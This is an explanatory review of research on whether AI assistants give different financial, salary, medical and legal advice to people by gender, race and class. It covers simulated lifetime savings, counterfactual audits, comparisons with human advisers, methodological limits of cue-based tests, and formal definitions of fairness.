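Nobody can say whether a 30-year-old should keep 63% or 65% of their savings in stocks, and few people would care which figure an assistant gave them. But savings can grow for forty years, and an assistant that gives one group slightly more cautious advice may do so every time its members ask. To measure how much such differences add up, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated whole lives in which people follow a model's advice every year.

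### A simulated life on AI advice

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser. The first described their finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to invest. The researchers then checked for AI-written and overly vague responses, which left 952 people. Only about a third mentioned a dollar amount when describing their finances.

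The simulation follows 1,000 simulated people who start at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. In the paper's example, one of them is 26, earns $68,810 and has $24,380 in savings. The simulation picks a random request from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, in this case a 25-year-old who wants to go out more without running down their savings. It replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's, and GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words. The answer suggests keeping three to six months of essential spending somewhere safe, investing perhaps 15% to 25% of pay, and opening a separate account for fun. A second model converts this advice into dollar amounts: $44,378 to spend, $5,400 for safe savings and $12,445 for stock funds. The simulation then draws a pay rise and a year of market returns, and the person turns 27 with about $43,300.

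GPT-5.2 has no memory of earlier years, and the next simulated year's request usually comes from someone else. Each simulated life therefore reflects what many people ask rather than one person's habits.

### Most people would save and invest better

A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Almost all the simulated people owned stock funds and had passed $10,000 by age 30, and they typically retired with more than $1 million. The model recommended holding about 65% in stocks on average, and less after about age 45, which is broadly in line with economic theory.

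This comparison makes the advice look more effective than it would be, because it assumes people follow the advice every year, which real people do not. A fairer test applies one round of advice to the respondents' actual finances. That would raise the share who own stocks by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average proportion of savings in stocks by about 5 points. In MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), Choukhmane calls the overall result surprising, because such systems could easily have reinforced bad habits or told people what they wanted to hear. The result is also some evidence against the worry that AI trained to satisfy users leaves them with whatever they already had in mind.

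The advice had weaknesses too. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model's advice cut their spending by a similar percentage, even though they had savings for that situation. In retirement, the model almost never recommended withdrawing more than 4% of savings a year, a rule of thumb that left people spending less than they could afford. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

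### Differences of 4% to 6% by age 60

To compare groups, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with requests from one group at a time. They kept incomes, job losses and market returns the same, so any difference in wealth had to come from what people wrote and how the model replied.

| Whose requests led to less wealth | Compared with | Difference in wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
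| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in stocks |
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) | 4.3% less saved in total |

The dollar figures are based on average wealth and the percentages on average log wealth, so two different dollar amounts can both correspond to 4.1%. The groups also overlap, so adding the rows together would not give the loss for a woman with no experience of AI.

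People with lower financial literacy received advice to save slightly more, but not enough to make up for holding fewer stocks. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, their requests included less information about their situation, so their advice was less personalised. The $60,000 difference between women and men excludes any difference in pay, because both groups had the same simulated incomes. A woman who also followed advice to aim for a lower salary would fall further behind.

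### Separating what people write from how the model reacts

Women might receive more cautious advice because they ask for different things, or because the model answers the same request differently when it comes from a woman. Economists call the first a demand effect and the second a supply effect. Ordinary conversations mix the two, because a user's gender can affect both what she asks and how the model responds.

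Choukhmane and colleagues separated them by taking the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and adding either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Half of the men's requests therefore carried a woman's label, and the reverse. They then fitted this formula to the recommended change in stock funds each year:

change = D × (a woman wrote it) + S × (the label says woman) + average for people of similar age, income and employment

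Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. D measures demand, because it compares requests by women and men that carry the same label. S measures supply, because the random labels are unrelated to what the requests contain. The estimates are −0.96 percentage points for D and −0.54 for S. The table shows how recommended stock funds differ, in percentage points, from those for a man's request with a man's label.

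| | "I am a man" | "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man wrote the request | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman wrote the request | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two thirds of the 1.50 points therefore came from demand and one third from supply. This split is approximate, because the statistical range for the label effect is about 0.25 to 0.83 points, and it covers only a single year's advice. MIT Sloan applies the split to the $60,000 difference in wealth, but the paper warns against this because the labelled requests are not the ones people originally wrote.

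The demand effect reflects differences in wording. Women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "pay", and more often mentioned debt and safe places to keep money. Men more often used "strategy", "crypto" and "growth". What people mention can change the advice a good deal. When requests mentioned financial hardship, the model recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower, even after controlling for income and wealth. When they mentioned inflation or a possible recession, it recommended more saving and fewer stocks.

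Some of the demand effect may be a supply effect, because a request full of words that women use more often might lead a model to infer that a woman wrote it, regardless of the label. In the simulated conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, stereotyped interests sometimes outweighed a user's stated gender in the model's internal representation. If something similar happened here, the label captures only part of how GPT-5.2 treats women, and the experiment cannot show how large that part is.

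Race labels had almost no effect. Adding "I am Black" instead of "I am White" changed the recommended allocation to stock funds by 0.03 points, and "I am Asian" lowered it by 0.16, which could easily be chance. What people wrote mattered more, but it did not consistently favour white respondents. Requests by Black respondents led to 0.66 points more in stock funds than requests by white respondents, and requests by Asian respondents led to 0.65 points less. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may train models more strictly to avoid treating people differently by race than by gender. They add that such training would teach a model to handle explicit statements of race carefully, but a name or a dialect could still affect its advice.

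All these effects are small compared with the model's ordinary variation. Across five runs of the same request, the recommended proportion in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation), more than four times the full gender difference. But random variation raises the recommendation in some years and lowers it in others, so much of it cancels out over a working life, while a consistent difference accumulates.

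### One word changed in 33 models

A larger comparison suggests that the supply effect is not limited to GPT-5.2. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, sent identical requests to 33 models from five companies, changing only "man" to "woman". The models recommended that women put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds than men. The gap appeared across companies, and in newer and more complex models as well as older and simpler ones.

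This is more than three times the label effect that Choukhmane and colleagues found, but one figure is a gap in the whole recommended portfolio and the other is a gap in how much a portfolio changes in one year. Foltyn and Olsson also wrote their own requests, while Choukhmane and colleagues used requests from the public.

A simple calculation shows what 1.8 points could be worth. Suppose a man and a woman each invest $10,000 and leave it alone. Her savings earn 5% a year, and stocks earn 5 points a year more than safe investments. His extra 1.8% in stocks then adds 0.018 × 5, or 0.09 points, to his return each year. After 40 years, the ratio of his savings to hers is:

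(1.0509 ÷ 1.05)⁴⁰ ≈ 1.035

| Years | Woman | Man | His lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $16,289 | $16,429 | 0.9% |
| 20 | $26,533 | $26,992 | 1.7% |
| 30 | $43,219 | $44,345 | 2.6% |
| 40 | $70,400 | $72,854 | 3.5% |

If they saved the same amount every year instead of investing a lump sum, his lead after 40 years would be about 2.2%, because the later savings have less time to grow. The same arithmetic accounts for most of the $60,000 difference in the simulation. Stocks there earn 6.4 percentage points a year more than safe savings, so holding 2.9 points less in stocks lowers the yearly return by nearly 0.2 points before tax. Someone who saves steadily from 22 to 60 would end up with roughly 4% less, or a slightly smaller gap after tax.

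These are average results, and the man's is higher because he takes more risk. If stocks do badly for long enough, the woman ends up ahead, and someone who would worry a lot about a falling market may prefer to hold fewer stocks. The calculation also assumes that both follow the advice exactly and that the gap never changes.

Foltyn and Olsson found that the gap shrank, but did not disappear, when the request included more information about the investor, as the statistical discrimination formula predicts. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) went further and gave three recent models full profiles of 1,000 invented investors, including their risk tolerance, goal, income and how long they planned to invest. Each model chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks, five times for every investor.

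The models' choices depended mostly on investors' risk tolerance and how long they planned to invest. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no detectable difference between men and women, though the test could have missed very small differences. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly less cautious with women, the opposite of the usual pattern. Gemini was slightly more cautious with non-white investors. For one investor near the borderline, it had an estimated chance of about 37% of recommending the riskiest portfolio if he was white, and 27% to 29% if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian. Few real users will describe themselves as fully as these invented investors, since most of Choukhmane and colleagues' respondents gave no dollar figures.

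### Seven chatbots and three households

A University of Georgia study shows larger differences, but the evidence is weaker. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports that the researchers asked seven chatbots how much to keep for emergencies, how to invest $300,000, and how much to withdraw each year in retirement, varying only the person's race and gender. According to Quartz (2026), they used the free versions in August 2025 and compared households headed by a white man, a white woman and an African American man.

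Different chatbots recommended emergency savings ranging from $19,500 to $37,500 for the same family with an income of $100,000. Claude gave the highest figure to all three households. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. In one example from Mahajan's Indian audit, however, the recommendation was six months' expenses for a man and at least three months' for a woman.

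Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggests that a model may assume a minority man would take longer to find a new job. A larger emergency fund would make sense if that were true of him, but it leaves him less money to invest, so it can slow the growth of his savings as a more cautious portfolio would.

DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds for the African American man's household and 30% for the other two. On $300,000, that is a difference of $135,000 in bonds. The request described the investor as having a low tolerance for risk, so the Black man arguably got the more suitable answer. Meta AI instead recommended the most stocks to the African American man and the most bonds to the white woman, so the chatbots did not share a racial pattern.

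Neither account mentions the researchers repeating their questions, so ordinary variation between answers could explain some of the differences. Peat reports that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement for everyone, but Quartz reports that two recommended 5% for some people. The study is better evidence that chatbots disagree with each other than that they treat Black and white people differently.

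### Human advisers treat men and women differently too

People who distrust a chatbot may go to a professional, who can have the same bias. In *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) gave advisers at four Italian pension funds descriptions of 25-year-old clients who differed only in gender. The advisers were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a stock-heavy portfolio to a woman than to a man. The researchers estimated from past returns that these women would retire with 13.4% less capital than otherwise identical men.

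The advisers had no obvious reason to do this. They worked for fixed fees, so they earned no more by selling one portfolio than another, and they did not rate the women as noticeably more cautious or less knowledgeable about money. When the researchers told some advisers about the bias, the gap disappeared in the next case those advisers considered. Curi and colleagues conclude that the bias was largely unconscious.

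Financial incentives can make advice worse. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (2025) examined 27,000 meetings at a large German bank and found that advisers gave women more self-serving advice. Men were more likely to get a rebate on sales fees and less likely to be recommended the bank's own expensive funds. The advisers seem to have used gender as a proxy for how much a client knew about finance, which is statistical discrimination. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found that human advisers' recommendations also strongly reflected their own portfolios. However, Curi and colleagues cite one experiment with human advisers that found no meaningful difference by gender.

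The 13.4% for Italian advisers and the 4.1% for GPT-5.2 are not directly comparable. The two calculations use different returns, and the Italian advisers had to choose among a few portfolios, so a small leaning could change the whole recommendation. However, the Italian figure compares identical clients, while GPT-5.2's includes differences in what men and women wrote, which makes the Italian result look even worse. It is still fair to conclude that switching from a human adviser to an AI model need not make the gender gap worse, and might reduce it.

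A model can repeat the same bias with millions of people, while Italian advisers differ from one another. It may also react to much subtler signals than a stated gender. In an early test reported in *Implicit bias in LLMs* (2024), Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav asked GPT-4 for financial advice on behalf of people whose professions only suggested a gender. According to Curi and colleagues' summary, the advice for women was more cautious and sometimes patronising.

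### Class differences in how people use AI

Choukhmane and colleagues did not compare requests by social class, and their sample included too few people on the lowest incomes. The best available evidence on class is about general chatbot use. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (*The AI Gap*, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 of their real requests. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and the researchers counted steps 1 to 3 as lower class and 8 to 10 as upper class.

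People higher on the ladder used chatbots more often, and more for work, study, writing, coding and data analysis. Those lower down used them more for entertainment, general conversation and factual questions. If the simulation is right that experience with AI leads to better financial advice, people with less money may get worse advice because they have less of that experience. But Gallup's finding that financially stressed Americans who sought guidance were more likely than others to use AI is evidence against this. The experienced users in the simulation may also have differed in other ways that led to better advice, such as being more interested in money.

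The requests also differed in length, averaging 27.0 words for lower-class participants, 22.3 for middle-class and 18.4 for upper-class. Upper-class participants used slightly more abstract language, and lower-class participants were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you". These figures don't support the idea that poorer people tell chatbots less, although longer requests don't necessarily contain more useful information, since some of the extra words are greetings.

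Bassignana and colleagues recruited native English speakers from an online survey platform, where people are probably more comfortable with technology than others of their class, so the true differences may be larger. The researchers also did not test whether the requests led to worse answers, so the link from class to wealth through financial advice remains a guess. The strongest reason to suspect such a link is the large effect of mentioning hardship. Someone used to worrying about money may describe their finances as a struggle even in a good year, and the model may then recommend saving less than they could manage.

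### Why treating requests equally leaves advice unequal

A model that ignored gender and class would still give different groups different advice. Suppose two people each have $20,000, a secure job and no debts, but one asks for a growth strategy and the other asks how to keep the money safe for the family. A model with no other information about them should give different answers. A counterfactual audit of either request would find no gap. But if men ask the first question more often and women the second, men will still hold more stocks on average. In Choukhmane and colleagues' figures, removing the label effect would have cut the yearly difference from 1.50 points to 0.96.

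Whether the remaining difference is unfair depends on why people ask different questions. Two people can send the same message about savings accounts, one because they understand stock funds and prefer a savings account, and the other because they have never heard of stock funds. An answer that keeps closely to the question is right for the first person, but it can leave the second with less wealth because they didn't know to ask about stock funds.

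A model can reduce this problem by mentioning what the user left out, and GPT-5.2 often did. High-yield savings accounts came up in 59% of its answers but only 3.5% of requests, and keeping money within easy reach came up in 84% of answers and 6% of requests. Even so, less financially literate people still ended up with fewer stocks.

### When equal advice has unequal results

People who ask similar questions and get similar answers can still fare very differently. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and gave a random selection access to a business assistant based on GPT-4. The later journal version found no detectable effect on average revenue and profits. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that had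 been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

The researchers found no sign that weaker businesses had asked different questions or received different advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions the owners carried out. For instance, an assistant might suggest both cutting prices and finding a new supplier, and an owner with thin profit margins who cuts prices could lose money on every sale.

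GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might ask about the owner's margins before suggesting a price cut. The entrepreneurs' experience also points to a limitation of the simulated lives, which assume that everyone follows all of the advice. Real savers choose which parts to follow, and someone who opens the suggested account for fun spending but skips the monthly investment could end up with less money than if they had never asked for advice.

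## How far the measurements can be trusted

Nearly every gap reported so far comes from a counterfactual audit, and most of those audits signalled the user's group in only one way. An audit that uses names can support a conclusion about women in general only if other signals of gender, such as an explicit statement, writing style or an earlier conversation, would have produced similar results. Two large studies from 2026 tested that assumption and found it often fails.

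### The same group, signalled in different ways

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal rights. One question was whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. The researchers signalled the user's race with a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation by a real person, or a stored note such as "User is a Black male". They chose questions where race and gender should make no difference and required the models to reply with yes, no or a number.

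For each question, the researchers calculated how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then measured how strongly these shifts correlated between cues. The Black and white versions of the same cue shifted the answers in almost the same pattern, with a correlation of about 0.98. Different cues for the same group correlated less strongly, at about 0.66 on average. Names and stated identities agreed fairly closely (0.84), while dialect agreed poorly with the other cues (0.49).

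Adding a name or a conversation therefore affected the pattern of answers more than changing the race it suggested. The models could still have been racially biased, because a correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of answers. In this invented example, a model recommends salaries for three jobs.

| Change from the answer without a cue | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
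| White-sounding name | +$1,000 | −$500 | +$2,500 | +$1,000 |
| Black-sounding name | +$500 | −$1,000 | +$2,000 | +$500 |

The correlation between the two rows is exactly 1, yet the user with the Black-sounding name gets $500 less for every job. Two cues could also produce the same average gap while correlating weakly.

The stronger objection to single-cue audits comes from the average gaps, which Tonneau and colleagues compared for each of the nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, and chance could not easily explain the difference. The same was true of gender. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. A single-cue audit would have contradicted the majority of cues on the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases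 for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority can be wrong, though, and some of these reversals may involve tiny gaps, since names usually produced nearly equal results.

Random variation between answers was too small to explain the differences between cues. In a smaller set of repeated runs, GPT-5.2's average salary recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the cue. Repeating the same requests typically changed an average by less than $700.

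The cues disagree partly because models recognise some of them far more easily than others. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time if the note stated their race. They did so 5% to 36% of the time from names, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from their dialect, but dialect still produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other models'. It may have been reacting to the grammar or the reading level. If so, the audit would have been wrong to describe the altered advice as a response to race, although speakers of African American English receive that advice either way.

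### Stated traits may exaggerate the problem

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compared six cues in seven models, using 10.5 million answers, and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. These correlations compare the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues compared shifts from a baseline, so the two results need not conflict. A model will recommend more pay for a surgeon than for a cashier whatever information it has about the user, so two sets of salary recommendations agree closely even if the cues affect them in different ways.

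The study's comparisons between groups fit Tonneau and colleagues' results better. The researchers tested eight kinds of task for differences by age, gender and race, 24 combinations in all. Twenty showed a significant difference when the user stated the trait, but only one did when the model received a name in its background instructions. Real conversation histories, the most natural cue, produced differences in nine combinations, and only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences under any other cue.

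Several results in earlier sections, including some of the salary audits, come from prompts that stated the user's trait outright. The model may treat such a statement as a request to tailor the answer, since people rarely mention their gender or race for no reason. These results show what a model can do with the information, but they probably overstate how much its advice changes when it has to infer the trait.

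### Real conversations before the question

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) avoided artificial cues by using about 8,000 real conversations between 1,396 people and language models. They added an unrelated question about medicine, law, government benefits, politics or pay to the end of each conversation, then compared the answers that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to people from different groups.

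Both models often answered Black users differently from white users, and women differently from men. In some subjects this affected more than half of the questions. But the differences did not consistently favour the groups with higher status. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users, while Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Both generally told non-white users, including Black users, to seek medical care more often than they told white users with the same symptoms. This advice might protect them or cost them a day's pay unnecessarily. Both were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits. On legal questions, the groups that did better with Llama tended to do worse with Qwen3.

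The result for age changes with the cue. Older people received lower salary recommendations in this study, where the models saw only their conversations. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, stating an older age raised the recommendation by up to $5,000. The two studies used different models, so the cue may not fully explain the difference.

The figure of "more than half of the questions" can make the effect seem larger than it is. Kearney and colleagues counted a yes-or-no question as affected if the model's probability of saying yes differed significantly between groups, even if users would nearly always have seen the same answer. For medicine and law, they also selected the questions on which the model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of the experiment with other models and recorded the actual answers. The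 two groups furthest apart received different answers to at most about 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no questions. The largest average salary gap that Kearney and colleagues found was just over $400.

It is also unclear what caused the gaps, because conversations differ in topic as well as writing style. Kearney and colleagues controlled for whether participants had been asked to discuss their values, something controversial or anything they liked, but not for the topics they chose. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that people who had discussed pets were more often told to see a doctor, and that people in Europe and the Americas discussed pets more. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so a gap between Black and white users is also largely a gap between people from different continents.

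Neplenbroek and colleagues directly compared the influence of topic with that of group. The table shows how much Gemma's salary recommendations differed, on average, between two users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Belonging to different groups added $3 to $14 to the difference, while discussing different topics added more than $170. Most of the variation remained even when two users were in the same group and discussed the same topic, so other features of the conversation must matter more than either.

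To test whether a model reacts to someone's race, researchers should compare people who discuss the same topics. They should not remove the effect of topic when measuring whether Black users get worse advice in practice, because real users bring those topics to the model.

These studies are not fully independent of one another. Tonneau and colleagues, Neplenbroek and colleagues and *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* all took questions from Kearney and colleagues and used some of the same conversations, so a flaw in that material could affect all four studies.

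### OpenAI's test of names

Outside researchers rarely know what people ask a chatbot, but OpenAI does. For their 2024 study of names, Eloundou and colleagues used about 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT subscribers. They sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice, and tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

One of the six, GPT-4o, also acted as the grader. It compared pairs of replies to the same message, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's. It did not know which was which, and had to judge whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers then calculated:

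net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit its reverse

The subtraction cancels out differences that arise by chance. Suppose a model answers the ambiguous request for "ECE" projects with teaching ideas half the time and engineering ideas half the time, regardless of the user's name. In 25% of pairs the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another 25% the reverse will happen, so the net rate is zero.

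The overall rate of under 0.1% does not show that the models differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, exceeded 2% on requests for a story, while all the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Across 19 tasks, including career and medical advice, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. This is the most direct evidence available on how such training changes answers to users, and it counts against the worry that the training strengthens stereotypes. However, it covers only stereotypes that a grader can recognise in a single pair of replies. If one reply recommended a salary of $68,000 and the other $66,000, a grader would probably see no stereotype, even if women usually got the lower figure.

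The results for race are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o's judgements correlated closely with people's for gender (0.86), less closely for Black and white names (0.67) and poorly for Hispanic and white names (0.34). The rates of stereotyping also depended on how the model learned the name. Gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. The software introduced that profile with a warning that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

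OpenAI built the models, chose the measure, supplied the grader and held the data. That doesn't make the results wrong, and few outsiders could have tested so many real requests. Nobody else can repeat the study exactly because the messages are private, but the researchers published instructions for running similar tests on invented profiles. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the study looked mainly at English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and that information other than names probably matters too. Names produced some of the smallest gaps in both studies that compared cues, so a low rate for names is weak evidence about other cues.

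*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies should test their own systems rigorously and disclose enough about their users and personalisation for outside researchers to run their own tests.

### Studies that found little or nothing

Studies of investment advice can disagree without either being wrong. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found no evidence of discrimination by gender. Foltyn and Olsson tested 33 models and found that they advised women to hold 1.8 percentage points less in stocks than men.

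The study that found no gap used profiles that included the investor's experience and attitude to risk, and the gap Foltyn and Olsson found shrank when they gave the models more information. A study with only 64 profiles could also miss a difference of 1.8 points.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* reports that, for GPT 5.5, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gender effect only if the odds ratio was at least 1.51. For example, if a man had a 50% chance of being recommended a riskier portfolio, a woman's chance would have to be above about 60% or below about 40% for the study to have that chance of detecting the difference. The study therefore rules out a large effect of gender on fully described investors, but not a small one.

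Offering only three portfolios also made small gaps hard to see. The models picked the same portfolio all five times for 83% to 92% of investors. A model that leaned two percentage points towards caution for women would still choose the same portfolio for most men and women with matching profiles. If the model could name any percentage, the lean would show up in every answer.

### One-word answers, invented users and very large samples

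Forcing a model to reply with one word or number makes its answers easy to compare, but changes what researchers measure. A model that gives yes and no almost equal probability may switch its answer because of a trivial cue, whereas a normal reply would describe the warning signs and leave the decision to the user. The restriction also hides what a normal reply would leave out, its tone, and the order of its suggestions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* included one open-ended task, writing about political issues, and found few differences between groups, but one small task can't show that longer answers are generally fairer.

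Invented users cause a different problem. Their profiles tend to contain only what the researcher wants to test, so a trait that would be one detail among hundreds in a real person's history stands out most. Studies that use requests written by the public, as Choukhmane and colleagues did, are more realistic, but the researchers still had to add the labels themselves. Researchers also usually test the bare model. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.2 without the instructions and filters that surround it in ChatGPT, and switched off its reasoning to save money.

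Very large samples can make trivial gaps statistically significant. In the invented example of the lawyers' child and the cleaners' child, 50,000 answers for each child would cut the standard error to about $10, making a salary gap of $20 statistically significant. Eloundou and colleagues note that with so many messages, differences of less than 1% can be significant. Their grader rated the replies to women as using simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, but people often disagreed with its ratings.

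Sending more requests doesn't make the evidence more varied. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests, but they built them from 501 questions and tested three models.

Striking results also get more attention than dull ones. Kearney and colleagues describe the models in their abstract as "extremely sensitive" to signs of identity, but only the body of the paper reports that the salary gaps were at most a few hundred dollars. The press reported a single pair of answers from o3 that differed by $120,000, while the averages from the same research got less attention. Nobody knows how many audits found no gap and were never written up.

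Researchers' choices about what to count also affect comparisons between models. *HALF* (2025) scored eight models for fairness on 12 sets of tests. GPT-4.1 came second when every test counted equally and fourth when tests with more serious potential harms counted for more. Bias in one area was also a poor predictor of bias in another, so an audit of a model's pay advice provides little evidence about its medical advice.

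Companies replace the models faster than researchers can study them. Tonneau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and by 3 September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Newer models are not always fairer. Akpinar and colleagues found a gap in accuracy between advanced and beginning readers in one model, and that gap had largely closed in its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Born and colleagues still found large salary gaps in models from 2026.

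### What a convincing study would need

The most useful study would follow real users of a current assistant, with their consent. The assistant would answer a random half of their requests without its stored memories. This random assignment would let researchers measure how much the memories change the advice given to richer and poorer users, without inventing users or rewriting their requests.

A study could detect a small gap without millions of requests. If the recommended share of savings in stocks varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 1,100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.8 points. The researchers would have to state in advance which gap they were looking for and how large it must be to matter, and publish the result even if they found nothing.

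Memory is only one cue, so the study would also need to vary other cues that real people give. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the results for each separately instead of averaging them, and checking what else each one changes, such as length or reading level. Raters who do not know which group a user belongs to should judge the full answers, including what the answers leave out.

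*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes that every claim about a product's fairness come with a record of the exact model, the instructions and filters around it, its default settings and its rules for refusing requests. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a later result differs because the model changed or because the test did.

Finally, researchers would have to find out how people used the advice and what resulted, such as the salary they asked for and the one they got. That could take months or years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. If the researchers kept the original requests, they could run them again on each new version and check whether the same gap in advice remained.

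## When different advice for different people is justified

An audit can show that two groups received different advice, but not whether they should have. Three cases help compare the main views on that question. An assistant tells a woman with a job offer to negotiate for parental leave, although she never mentioned children. It suggests cheaper universities to a student from a poor family. It recommends safe investments to someone with $1,500 in savings.

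### Advice that ignores group membership

One view is that advice should never depend on the user's group. Keeping the trait out of the model's input doesn't guarantee this, because other features can stand in for it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an imaginary car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to choose red cars. People of one race also tend to choose red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges people of that race, even though it doesn't record anyone's race.

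Kusner and colleagues propose a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness. A system meets it if it would have treated the person the same way had they belonged to another group. The formal definition is:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a), for every output y and every other group a′

Here Ŷ is the system's advice, A is the protected trait, X is everything else the system can observe about the person, and U is the hidden background causes, such as how aggressively someone drives. A←a′ means changing the person's group to a′ and letting everything the group affects change with it. The formula requires that, given all we know about this woman, each possible piece of advice be exactly as likely as it would have been if she had been a man.

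A counterfactual audit changes only the label, so it tests for something different from counterfactual fairness. Suppose growing up poor lowers a student's school average by 10 points, through worse teaching and evening jobs. A poor student with an average of 70 would have had 80 in a richer family, so a counterfactually fair assistant must advise her as it would a rich student with 80. An audit would compare her with a rich student who also has 70, and would show a gap in her favour. An assistant that gave both students with 70 the same advice would pass the audit without being counterfactually fair.

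Silva (2024) explains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that counterfactual fairness also differs from demographic parity, which only requires groups to get a recommendation equally often. An assistant could recommend leading universities to 30% of rich students and 30% of poor ones, but choose the rich ones by ability and the poor ones at random. This would satisfy demographic parity, but many able poor students would have got better advice if they had been rich.

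The parental leave suggestion is unfair by this definition if the assistant would not have made it had the same person been a man. The other two cases are harder because Kusner and colleagues leave open which traits deserve protection. If class is one of them, the strict definition would stop the assistant from simply basing its advice on the $1,500, because growing up poor affects how much people can save. The assistant might then recommend shares to someone who is one car repair away from debt. Kusner and colleagues mention looser versions that allow some effects of a trait to count, but someone still has to decide which effects are acceptable grounds for advice, because the formula doesn't specify them.

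*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the related objection that anyone applying the definition must first choose which imagined worlds to compare. They must decide, for example, whether the woman would have entered the same profession and asked the same question if she had been a man. Different answers can lead to different verdicts on the same advice.

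### Differences that advice should reflect

Giving everyone the same advice can also do harm. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, whose bodies clear the drug more slowly. An assistant that quoted the men's dose to everyone would leave some women unfit to drive the next morning.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use that term for a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They therefore compiled 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction. One asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Presbyterians, to Reform Jews or to neither. The two main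 measures are:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. It scores 0.6 for difference awareness (600/1,000) and 0.75 for contextual awareness (600/800).

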